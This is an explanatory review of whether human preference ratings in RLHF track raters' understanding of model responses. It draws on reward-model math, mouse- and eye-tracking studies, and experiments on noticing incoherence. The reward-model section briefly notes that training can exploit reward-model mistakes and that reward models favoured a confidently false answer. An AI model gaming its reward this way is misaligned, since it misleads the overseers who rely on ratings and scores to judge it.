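# Whether human preference ratings track comprehension of language-model outputs

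## What preference ratings are and what it would mean for them to track comprehension

A preference rating is a person's choice between two responses to the same prompt, or a score that implies such a choice. The person is called a rater, and the responses usually come from a language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Companies that build language models use preference ratings to train them, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank them by how often raters pick one model's responses over another's. The practice is still current. ConductAtlas, a website that compares platform policies, quotes documentation for the model Claude Opus 4.8 in which Anthropic states that workers on data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection".

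Both uses assume that raters tend to pick the better response because they have seen what makes it better. To do that, they have to comprehend the responses, which means knowing what each one says, whether its parts fit together and whether it answers the prompt. But a rater can also choose by surface features, which are visible without understanding the content, such as length, formatting, tone or the number of citations. Ratings track comprehension if they depend on what the raters have understood. A rough test is to imagine garbling the content of the winning response while keeping its length, layout and tone the same. If the ratings track comprehension, the garbled response should win much less often.

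### The rating task

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference-rating task given to 300 people on Prolific, a website for small paid jobs. Each rater completed a tutorial with instructions, two examples and two practice items, and then judged ten pairs of responses. For each pair, the screen showed a prompt and the two responses, placed left and right at random. The instructions told raters to read the dialogue and both responses carefully, reread whatever they wanted, and decide which response was more helpful. After choosing, they ticked a reason from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Because the study was about reading, the researchers also blurred the text, so raters had to uncover it with the mouse. Raters earned $3 for the whole set. A pair with its prompt averaged 300 to 350 words, so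 the set required 3,000 to 3,500 words of reading, not counting the tutorial.

The pairs came from a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built at Anthropic and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the helpfulness part of the dataset, raters wrote their own prompts, chatting with a model about anything they wanted help with. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, on a scale that also recorded how strong the preference was. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest preference and counted all the others equally. In one worked example from the rater instructions, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and a sample response includes the claims that 70% of owners with several pets have problems and that feeding the animals side by side always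 works. Bai and colleagues explain in the instructions that the advice is wrong and the statistic made up, and they ask raters to check specific claims. But they also write that they did not expect much fact-checking, and that raters often preferred responses with links that did not work.

Raters who are paid per item have a reason to hurry. Bai and colleagues got about 80% of their data from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and observed that its fee per task encouraged quicker conversations. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. By contrast, dev.ua, citing Business Insider, reports that two contractors who reviewed code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code said they got $280 for a task of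 about an hour. Findings about one of these groups may not apply to the other.

### From choices to a reward model

Raters can compare only some of the responses a model might write, so RLHF uses their choices to train a scoring rule that can be applied to other responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models this way. The researchers first trained a language model on responses that people had written. They then had raters rank several responses to the same prompt, and used the rankings to train a reward model. Given a prompt and a response, the reward model produces a single number, and it was trained to give higher numbers to the responses raters preferred. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to write responses that got high numbers.

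The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every response has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a rater picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

It is more convenient to work with scores that can be any number, positive or negative, so one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by A's strength then gives

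P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.4. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the prediction is that three raters in four will pick A. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference enters the formula.

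Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. For a single comparison, the penalty is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the penalty is about 0.29 if the rater picked A and about 1.39 if the rater picked B, and picking B also produces an adjustment to the scores three times as large. With many raters on the same pair, the adjustments cancel out when the predicted share equals the real one. If 75 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting difference is log 3, or about 1.1. Ouyang and colleagues collected many comparisons per prompt by having raters rank four to nine responses at a time, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

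Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on rater choices kept out of training, and the models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. When the scores implied a 75% chance that raters would prefer a response, raters picked it about 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues used the same arithmetic to rank whole models, converting raters' choices between them into Elo scores, as in chess. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Good calibration is evidence that the scores predict raters' choices, but it doesn't show why raters made them.

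In the last stage of RLHF the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Leaving aside an optional extra term, Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the prompt and y the response, π(y | x) is the probability of that response under the model in training, and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the model before this stage. The subtracted term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from the starting model to limit how far training can exploit mistakes in the reward model. Raters don't judge responses at this stage, and the roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no human labels. Through the reward model, whatever the raters based their earlier choices on, whether good sense or good layout, shapes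 responses they will not see.

### Fluency, coherence and correctness

A text is fluent if it is smooth, grammatical and natural, whatever it says. It is coherent if its statements fit together and make sense as a whole, and correct if what it says is true. Here is a fluent text that is not coherent:

> Because the shop closes at six, it stays open until nine. Customers who arrive at eight find the doors locked, which leaves them an hour to browse.

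The text is grammatical and its connecting words are in their usual places, so someone who skims it may well think they have read something about opening hours.

Language models have produced real passages of this kind. In one pair from de Langis and colleagues' study, the prompt was a request for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response was a question about whether the user wanted something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other listed mayonnaise and mustard, followed by the claim that "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon". The rater whose reading the study displays chose the response about mayonnaise.

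Coherent text can still be wrong. Bai and colleagues discuss an answer that says American presidential elections have 270 electors in all and a candidate needs at least 250 of them to win. The real figures are 538 and 270. The two false numbers are consistent with each other, so only a reader who knows the facts or looks them up will object. Anthropic researchers had written this answer as the worse of two, and the better one simply admitted ignorance, but their reward models strongly preferred the false answer.

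Comprehension, as used here, covers whether the response is coherent and answers the prompt. Judging correctness usually takes knowledge from outside the text, so a reader can miss the error about the electors and still comprehend the response. Comprehension and correctness overlap when a false statement contradicts something else in the response, because an attentive reader can catch the contradiction without looking anything up.

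Raters do not always judge these qualities separately. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked raters to mark specific errors in responses, with separate categories for faulty grammar or spelling, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request and self-contradiction. As a check, they included responses that the same model had written to a different prompt. Raters ranked these below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they almost always noticed the mismatch. But they also marked the mismatched responses as false and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general opinion early and that it influences how they judge specific errors.

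### Reading, understanding and weighing

A rating tracks comprehension only if the rater reads the text, understands it, and bases the rating on that understanding. An invented example shows how each step can fail. A user writes that buses to the airport leave every 40 minutes, starting at 9:10, and asks when the next two leave. Response A is "9:50 and 10:30." Response B is chattier: "Good idea to plan ahead! With a bus every 40 minutes, the one after the 9:10 leaves at 9:50, and the next at 10:20. Try to be at the stop ten minutes early, as airport buses fill up quickly." Response B is wrong about the later bus, and a rater can tell without a timetable, because 10:20 is only 30 minutes after 9:50.

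Suppose that three raters, Ana, Ben and Carla, all choose B. Ana reads B only as far as 9:50, which she sees is right, and chooses it because it sounds helpful. She never reaches the mistake, so her rating fails at the reading step. Ben reads both responses in full but does not add 40 minutes to 9:50. He thinks they give the same answer and that B words it more nicely, so his rating fails at the understanding step. Carla does the sum and knows that B sends the traveller to the stop at the wrong time, but she chooses it anyway because she likes the tone and the tip about arriving early.

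Carla understood both responses and preferred the better-looking one, which few people would find odd if both had given the right times. Her rating fails at weighing only in the sense that what she understood about the buses did not decide it, so anyone who used her choice to find out which response is right would pick the wrong one. Whether she did the job badly depends on her instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A choice like Carla's might have been defensible under the earlier rule and a plain mistake under the later one.

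### Why the choice alone does not show which step failed

Ana, Ben and Carla all leave the same record, which is that they preferred B to A. Good choices have the same problem. One rater works out both times and picks A, while another glances at the screen and picks A because they like short answers. Their ratings are identical, so they train the reward model in the same way.

More raters do not help by themselves. If 75 out of 100 raters pick A, perhaps 50 did the sum and chose A, while the other 50 guessed and split evenly. All 100 may instead have done the sum, with 25 preferring B's manner, or perhaps nobody did it and 75 like short answers. The Bradley–Terry difference is 1.1 in every case.

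Agreement between raters is a poor guide to comprehension for a similar reason. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, whereas Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their raters and Anthropic's own researchers. Raters who share a liking for long answers will agree without reading much, and careful readers can disagree because they want different things, so the higher figure need not reflect more careful reading. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each of them may give the same answer every time, so repeating the question will not expose the difference.

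Ghafouri and colleagues also question whether there is always a preference behind a rater's choice. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and raters who are required to choose will do so even without a preference. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmfulness, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They grant that the problem is probably smaller when the responses clearly differ in quality, as they presumably would in the bus question, at least for raters who do the sum.

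A record of what a rater read can rule out some explanations for their choice, but not all of them. De Langis and colleagues note that a rater who skips most of the words may be careless, or may have an easy decision because one response is clearly worse. In their recording for the pair about beef patties, the rater's cursor rested for a relatively long time on the sentence about mayonnaise as a weapon. So this rater very likely read the strangest sentence on the screen and still chose the response that contained it. The rater may have missed that the sentence made no sense, or noticed and been amused, or been put off by the other response, which answered a question with another question.

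## How much of each response raters read

Reading is the easiest of the three steps to observe, because raters have to move their eyes over the text, or a cursor if the experimenters have hidden it. In their study with blurred text, de Langis and colleagues recorded every cursor movement and released the records as PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of responses with three raters per pair. They picked the pairs at random, but left out the longest tenth of the items and pairs in which both responses had fewer than three words. The chosen responses averaged 142 words, the rejected ones 130 and the prompts 84. All the raters were native English speakers with a Prolific approval rating of at least 95%, so they were probably more reliable than a random sample of online workers.

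### From cursor positions to reading times

The method comes from psychology, where *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024) introduced it as a cheap way to collect word-by-word reading times over the internet. The software blurs the text except for a small area around the tip of the cursor and logs where the cursor goes.

De Langis and colleagues recorded how long the cursor spent on each character and added up the times within each word to get a series of stops, each with a word and a duration. They discarded stops shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably passing over the word, and stops longer than 4,000 milliseconds, when the rater was probably distracted. A word's total reading time is the sum of its remaining stops. Word coverage is the share of words on which the cursor stayed for at least 160 milliseconds.

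There is good evidence that cursor times reflect reading times. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* used English passages for which other researchers had already published eye-tracking data, and the two sets of reading times correlated well. The correlation was higher than for self-paced reading, an older method in which people press a key to reveal each new word. Because cursor position is not a direct measure of gaze, *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), which uses the same method, calls its main measure "reveal time".

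One weakness of word coverage is that it depends on how people move the mouse. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* found that readers sometimes stop on individual words and sometimes move more steadily across the text, slowing down where it is difficult. Suppose a rater's cursor moves over "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon" at 35 milliseconds per character. The cursor spends at least 160 milliseconds on only five words: "interesting", "thing", "about", "mayonnaise" and "weapon". The rater's coverage is therefore 42%, even though they have seen all twelve words in 2.4 seconds, a fast but manageable 300 words a minute.

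### What raters covered and what they skipped

On average, raters in PreferRead covered 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of the words in the prompts. De Langis and colleagues expected coverage well below 100%, since people spend little time on words like "a" and "the". The figures therefore don't mean that raters left almost half of the text unread.

Research on ordinary reading supports this. In *Can We 'Read' the Eye-Movement Patterns of Readers?*, Dutch readers skipped the pronoun "hij" (he) between 77% and 86% of the time, depending on the group. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* explains that readers pick up information about words before looking at them, so they can often skip short ones. Skipping is not a sign of poor reading either, since native readers of Russian skipped more than learners did in *Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers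 with Typologically Distant L1 Background*.

Blurring complicates the comparison because it hides most of the words a reader would normally glimpse in advance. It also matters a great deal which words the cursor skips. If a rater's cursor rests on "shop" and jumps over the "the" beside it, the "the" was probably inside the clear area or easy to guess. But a rater whose cursor never reaches the last three lines can't have read them.

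De Langis and colleagues found that raters rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response, apart from the label "Assistant:", and skipped more as it went on. The pattern was stronger in rejected responses, where raters skipped an average of 21.7 words, compared with 15.6 in chosen ones, although the rejected responses were shorter. These averages can't include every word below the 160-millisecond limit, because 45% of words fell below it, which would be nearly 60 words in a 130-word response. De Langis and colleagues don't define a skipped word separately, so the comparison between chosen and rejected responses is more informative than the numbers themselves.

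The skipped endings are the study's most worrying result for comprehension. A rater who stops two-thirds of the way through a response can't notice that its last paragraph contradicts the first, or that it finally answers the question. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters recognize the worse response early and see no reason to finish it, which would often be sensible. But some raters may also come to like one response and then give the other less attention, which would produce the same gaps. Researchers could separate the two explanations by moving the same flaw from the start of a response to its end and checking whether raters still reject the response.

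Some skipping in PreferRead looks purposeful. In one item, the prompt is a conversation where a user asks how many egg yolks to eat a day, gets a long and confused reply about whether "yolk" means the same thing to both parties, and then asks whether that isn't too fatty. A rater spent more time on the user's questions than on the assistant's reply, which was reasonable because the task was to judge answers to the last question.

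The blur may itself have caused some of the skipping. When de Langis and colleagues tested the interface, 20 of the 68 people who filled in a survey commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because seeing so little text at once helped them concentrate, while seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down. Raters who find reading laborious have more reason to stop early, but those who concentrate better may read more. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the interface is less natural than ordinary reading and limit their conclusions to this setting. They also excluded the 1.9% of trials (one rater judging one pair) with coverage below 10%. Some of these may have been accidental clicks, but if others were raters who hardly read anything, the averages slightly overstate how much raters read.

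### Is skipping careless?

If raters who skip a lot of the text are careless, their choices should be closer to guesses, so they should disagree with other raters more often. PreferRead allows a test of this because three people judged every pair.

They didn't agree very much overall. De Langis and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

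α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. In PreferRead it was 0.25. If raters choose each of two options about equally often, two raters would agree on about 50% of pairs by chance, so an alpha of 0.25 implies that they agreed on about 62.5%. It also implies that all three raters agreed on about 44% of pairs, compared with 25% by chance.

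Raters can also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten raters judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and the task is different, but the result suggests that much disagreement between raters could arise because each rater's choices are unstable, not only because raters have different standards.

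De Langis and colleagues then compared raters who had made the same choice on a pair with raters who had made different ones:

| Average | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Word coverage | 58% | 57% |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between prompt and responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 16% | 13% |

The difference in coverage is tiny and could easily be due to chance. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily make ratings worse. An eye-tracking experiment on web pages, *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*, is consistent with this. Its participants skipped more words when skimming but still answered 86% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 91% when they read for comprehension.

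However, the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effect of skipping on agreement depends on why raters skip. Raters who stop early because a pair is easy will still agree, while those who stop early out of haste will guess and often disagree. A dataset with both kinds of skipping could easily show no overall link between coverage and agreement, even if the hurried ratings were worthless. Testing whether haste makes ratings worse would require comparing careful and hurried raters on pairs of equal difficulty. The skim-reading experiment is also limited, because a choice between two responses can depend on a single detail that a skimmer misses.

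Slower reading was associated with more disagreement among raters, whereas one would expect the opposite if more time meant better judgment. This is probably because hard pairs slow everyone down and also divide opinion. The difference is only about 7%, and it doesn't suggest that raters would agree more if they read faster.

De Langis and colleagues counted a part of the screen as re-read if the rater left it and later came back, ignoring visits of less than a second. Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected response in 25.4%. Among raters who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues think these raters were more interested in confirming that their favourite was good than in checking that the other response was bad. If so, their re-reading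 is a poor safeguard against preferences formed for the wrong reasons.

Re-reading was significantly more common among raters who agreed, but raters who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed more often, as did those who made more moves in total. About 18% of raters went back and forth. A single return may usually mean that the rater is checking a decision, and repeated returns that they can't make one, which would explain why re-reading was linked to agreement even though every return adds a move. How often people re-read did not depend on how similar the two responses were in meaning, at least by an automatic measure.

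Even raters who made the same choice mostly focused on different words. The difference between 16% and 13% overlap did not meet the study's threshold for significance, so there is little evidence that raters agree because they notice the same things.

### The rater who dwelt on the mayonnaise

De Langis and colleagues display the recording of the rater who chose the response about mayonnaise as text, with darker shading on words the rater spent more time on. The shading reflects how far each word's time is from the average, and they call a time "very long" if it is at least one standard deviation above.

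The dark shading on the claim about a weapon is a hint of understanding as well as reading. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* found that cursor times rise linearly with surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is given the words before it. "Weapon" is very unlikely in a sentence about mayonnaise, so someone following the sentence would probably stop there for a long time. But a person can slow down at an unexpected word without concluding that the response makes no sense. They may assume they missed a joke, or give up and move on.

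The trace gives even less information about how the rater weighed what they read. The chosen response, though odd, ends with an offer of more recipes, while the rejected one only asks a question, so a rater could have understood every word of both and still preferred the mayonnaise response. We would have to ask the rater what the sentence meant to know whether they had understood it. De Langis and colleagues also picked this single rater's recording as an illustration, so it can't show how common such choices are.

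### Eye tracking without the blur

An eye tracker can record where raters look without blurring the text. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they rated responses on a 27-inch screen in a laboratory. All of them had at least a master's degree from an institution that teaches in English. The study used 360 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, and paired each prompt with the two responses furthest apart in the ranking. Three participants worked on each set of 45 prompts, and they could skip up to 15 that they didn't feel qualified to judge.

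Participants read the prompt, saw and rated the two responses one at a time on separate screens, and then chose between them. The eye tracker took 60 measurements a second. Software identified fixations, which are the brief pauses when the eyes take in text, and the researchers assigned each one to the nearest word. They also corrected for vertical drift, an error that places a fixation on the line above or below the one the person is reading.

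The readers were highly educated and were judging prompts they had agreed to take on, but their eyes did not land on 51% of the words in responses that averaged only 58 words. Attentive readers evidently leave about half the words without a direct look, which is a good reason not to treat the 55% coverage in PreferRead as a sign of neglect. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because the first is based on eye fixations and PreferRead's is based on cursor stops of a minimum length.

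Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also found that raters made more fixations per word and spent more time per word on rejected responses. The effects were small. For total reading time, the average difference was 0.2 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, raters spent more time per word on the rejected response in about 58% of pairs.

The apparent conflict with PreferRead, where raters skipped more of the rejected responses, may not be real. The most serious reason for doubt is that "rejected" refers to the original volunteers' ranking. The participants' own choices matched that ranking in only 58% of trials, so in the other 42% they preferred the response labelled as rejected. The responses labelled as chosen were also considerably longer, and people may spend less time per word on a long text, as they did towards the end of responses in PreferRead. Participants also had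 to rate each response before moving on, so they had less opportunity to stop reading one as soon as the other looked better.

Some of the difference may come from the wording of the responses rather than from readers' opinions of them. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran the same comparison on reading times from a program that predicts eye movements from the words alone, and it also predicted slightly more reading time for the rejected responses. When they used only the responses on which all three participants had agreed, the predicted difference was no longer significant, but the difference in the recorded eye movements remained. So the wording probably explains part of the difference and something about the readers explains the rest, though with three people per text it is hard to say more.

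*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives clearer evidence that people read further into the responses they prefer. It used webcams to estimate where 59 Mechanical Turk workers were looking while they chatted with more recent models, including DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the text unblurred. The workers gave most of their attention to the early part of a response. Some barely read the responses, even though the researchers had already removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checking how much they looked at and how well they could summarize the conversation.

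Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which response a worker would choose. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A model that also used the gaze and cursor records was right 64% of the time. How people read therefore helps predict what they will choose, but the study does not settle whether reading more of a response made workers like it or the reverse.

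Webcams are much less precise than laboratory eye trackers, and de Langis and colleagues consider them unsuitable for tracking the small eye movements of reading. Logging an ordinary cursor over unblurred text is also an imperfect way to measure reading. In Chang and colleagues' data, the cursor followed the eyes closely on medium and long responses, because people had to move it to scroll, but only weakly on short ones.

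## Whether readers notice text that does not make sense

People can read a whole response and still not notice that it makes no sense. When OpenAI published samples from GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, some readers found that the texts seemed normal when they skimmed but made no sense when they read carefully. In one sample, scientists name a herd of unicorns after their distinctive horn, and in the next sentence each unicorn has four horns. In another, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. The same person could find a sample about Spanish history absurd but see nothing wrong with one about video games, because video games bored them. Some people noticed nothing odd even when an acquaintance asked them to look for flaws.

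Another explanation is that readers silently repair what they read. People often overlook a repeated "the" because they take in the sentence the writer meant. They may do the same with contradictions, and remember a sensible version that differs slightly from the text. Other readers did notice the oddities but attributed them to careless writing. Slowing down should help raters who skim, but it may not help those who repair the text, because they have already read the words and misunderstood them.

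All this evidence is observational. Nobody counted how many readers the samples fooled, the readers knew that a machine had written the texts, and OpenAI had picked out good ones. GPT-2 is also an old model. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had five newer models write short stories for 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1, the judge model, rated every story coherent. Raters today therefore probably see fewer and subtler contradictions than GPT-2's readers did. But experiments with old models can still be informative about their participants.

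Researchers have tested readers in two main ways. Some ask people to rate whole texts and then look for signs that the ratings depend on the content. Others tell people that a text may contain a fault and ask them to find it.

### Rating whole texts

*STORIUM* (Akoury, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a website of the same name, where people take turns writing a story together. The researchers trained GPT-2 to suggest the next entry. Writers on the site could ask for a suggestion, edit it, and then rate the original suggestion from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, relevance to the story and how much they liked it. Mechanical Turk workers also rated suggestions in this way, after seeing the background that the model had received. Three workers rated each entry, and each was paid $0.50 per rating, which the researchers expected to take two minutes. All the workers had completed over 1,000 tasks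 with a 99% approval rate.

The workers barely agreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.07 to 0.20. Even for fluency, which a person can judge without knowing the story, kappa was 0.17 for one version of the model and 0.11 for the other. When Akoury and colleagues repeated the test without the background, kappa for fluency rose to 0.46 and 0.33. The background can't have made the entries less grammatical, so the most likely explanation is that having more to read made workers less careful about everything.

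Akoury and colleagues concluded that most workers had not read the background at all. Mechanical Turk reported an average of ten minutes per task, more than enough to read everything. But they saw from the gaps between submissions that workers were opening several tasks at once, waiting a few minutes, and then submitting them in quick succession.

Low agreement alone doesn't show that the workers missed nonsense. A comparison with the writers is more telling:

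| Average rating (1 to 5) | Writers | Workers with background | Workers without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, first version | 2.55 | 3.32 | not asked |
| Relevance, second version | 2.47 | 3.27 | not asked |
| Coherence, first version | 3.41 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| Coherence, second version | 2.96 | 3.44 | 3.38 |

The two versions were the same model with different rules for choosing the next word. Writers thought the model's suggestions had little to do with their stories, and nine of the ten writers whom Akoury and colleagues interviewed named relevance as the main thing to improve. Workers gave relevance a middling score, as expected from people who hadn't read the story. Writers also found the second version clearly less coherent than the first, by 0.45 points. Workers who were given the background saw almost no difference in coherence, and those who weren't saw about half the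 difference that writers did. The comparison is rough because the groups rated different entries and writers know their own stories best.

A more direct check is to include a question with a known answer. *COMPASS* (2022), which describes a writing aid for novelists, cites a 2019 study by Ippolito and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers judged passages that filled gaps in stories. One question in 11 was such a check, and the workers' answers to it were close to random. Workers who fail the check are unlikely to judge the other ten questions reliably, since the differences there are presumably smaller.

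Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, instead asked readers to guess whether a person or a machine had written a text. They showed each of 780 Mechanical Turk workers five stories, news articles or recipes, cut off soon after 100 words. Workers who saw a mixture of human and GPT-2 texts were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw texts by GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

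Guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a different task from noticing nonsense, because either can write a clear recipe or a muddled one. The workers' explanations for their guesses are more relevant here. Clark and colleagues classified 150 explanations and found that 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as grammar or style, and 25% concerned what the text meant. The rest were beliefs about what machines can write. One worker read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son than at sea, and thought a machine wouldn't understand that kind of personal detail.

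Clark and colleagues then tried to train 1,170 new workers to distinguish machine text from human text. One group got written advice to look for repetition and false statements and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. A second group practised on three texts and read an explanation of each answer, and a third practised on pairs of one human and one machine text. Only practice on single texts improved accuracy significantly overall, and only to 55%. But it also doubled the share of workers' reasons that concerned content, to 50%. Three examples were therefore enough to make workers pay more attention to meaning, or at least mention it more. Either they still missed many faults, or the texts were too short to contain many.

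More skilled readers are better at telling machine writing from human writing. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that some have moved away from crowdsourcing websites because the task now takes experts. It cites Karpinska and colleagues (2021), who used English teachers, and Ippolito and colleagues (2020), who trained raters in person. According to Clark and colleagues, the raters Ippolito's team trained recognized texts from a version of GPT-2 71.4% of the time. All these rates are for models that are now several generations old, so they are probably a poor guide to how often anyone would recognize a current model's writing.

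### Searching for a fault

In *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021) created incoherent texts by replacing a sentence in the opening section of a Wikipedia article with one from an article on a similar subject. In one example, a biography of an Irish handball player continues with "It is a twelve time Asian Champion" before returning to his university team. They altered a little under half of the articles, each three to eight sentences long. They removed replacements that were too similar to the original sentence and favoured ones that a language model had trouble detecting.

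Five Mechanical Turk workers checked each text in the test set, knowing that it contained at most one intruder sentence. They selected the sentence that broke the flow or answered that there was none. Shen and colleagues paid above the Australian minimum wage and included an easy case in every batch of five as a quality check.

The workers were right about whether a text contained an intruder 66.6% of the time. Someone who always answered "none" would have been right 57.3% of the time. Finding the right sentence was harder, and here the workers scored 35.9% on a measure called F1:

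F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of selected sentences that were intruders, and recall is the share of intruders that workers selected. F1 is high only if both are high.

These results understate how well readers notice incoherence, because some intruders left the text coherent. Shen and colleagues sorted 100 of the altered texts by what was wrong with them. In one, a painter born in 1954 enrols at art school in 1947, which any attentive reader can notice. Another wrongly places an office tower on a beachfront avenue, which only a reader who knows the tower's location can notice. In 27 of the 100 texts, the only fault was of this second kind. A reader can understand a text and still miss a factual error like that.

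The paper's counts imply that the texts on which all five workers gave the same answer contained 581 intruders, and that the workers caught 177 and missed 404. Shen and colleagues examined 100 of the misses and found that 93 required fact-checking, which they had told the workers not to do. If that sample is typical, only about 28 of the 404 missed intruders were visible from the text alone, and the workers would have caught 177 of about 205 visible intruders, or 86%. They also raised false alarms on 11 of the 1,396 unaltered texts, and those 11 contained stray links or references that interrupted the flow.

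However, this calculation leaves out every text on which the workers disagreed. Those must include intruders that some readers noticed and others missed, so 86% is too high an estimate for a single reader. One of the researchers, who had every reason to try hard, attempted the task on 100 CNN news articles, half of them altered, and judged 74% of them correctly.

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) avoided the problem of outside knowledge by writing explicit contradictions into the last two sentences of short expository texts. In a text about politics, for example, one sentence says that voters keep changing their party and their favourite candidate, and the next explains "this stability". The experimenters told the readers, 94 psychology students, to search for contradictions, and first went through a practice text aloud, pointing out two. To get credit for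 a contradiction, a student had to write down the numbers of the two sentences and explain the conflict. Students also rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 4.

Glenberg and colleagues varied the length of the text and the wording of the contradiction. Half the students got a single paragraph, and the other half got the same paragraph after two introductory ones. The wording presented the contradictory information either as something already mentioned ("this stability") or as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). They expected contradictions worded as new conclusions to be harder to catch, because a reader can simply add a new conclusion to what they have learned so far. A reader who sees "this stability" looks back for the stability in question and finds the opposite.

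There were 47 students in each half, and each of them read one text with each wording. An "illusion of knowing" is a case in which the student missed the contradiction but rated their understanding at 3 or 4. The detection rates follow from the published counts:

| Length and wording | Found the contradiction | Illusion of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, already mentioned | 89% | 6% |
| One paragraph, new conclusion | 68% | 15% |
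| Three paragraphs, already mentioned | 64% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, new conclusion | 38% | 51% |

In the hardest condition, 29 of 47 students missed a direct contradiction between neighbouring sentences even though they were looking for one, and 24 of the 29 thought they had understood the text. Poor memory can't explain this, since the students had the text in front of them the whole time. Laziness alone probably doesn't explain it either, because students in the easiest condition found nearly all the contradictions. The last row is also the most relevant to preference ratings, because many model responses run to several paragraphs, and a model that contradicts itself will often do so in a new claim rather than when referring back to an old one.

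The students' confidence is a separate problem. Unlike raters who know they are lost, raters who miss a contradiction and feel that everything is clear have no reason to reread the response or say that they are unsure. If asked whether they understood it, they will sincerely answer yes.

### Comparing the two tasks

The workers in Akoury and colleagues' study gave nearly the same coherence scores to two sets of texts that writers thought quite different, while those in Shen and colleagues' study caught most of the intruders that were visible from the text, at least when they agreed. The studies differ in almost everything besides the task, so they don't establish that people can find nonsense when they search for it but don't notice it when they rate. Akoury and colleagues used GPT-2 story entries with a long background, while Shen and colleagues used a few sentences of Wikipedia. The faults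 in the stories were not planted, and their number is unknown. Shen and colleagues' workers also had a quality check in every batch.

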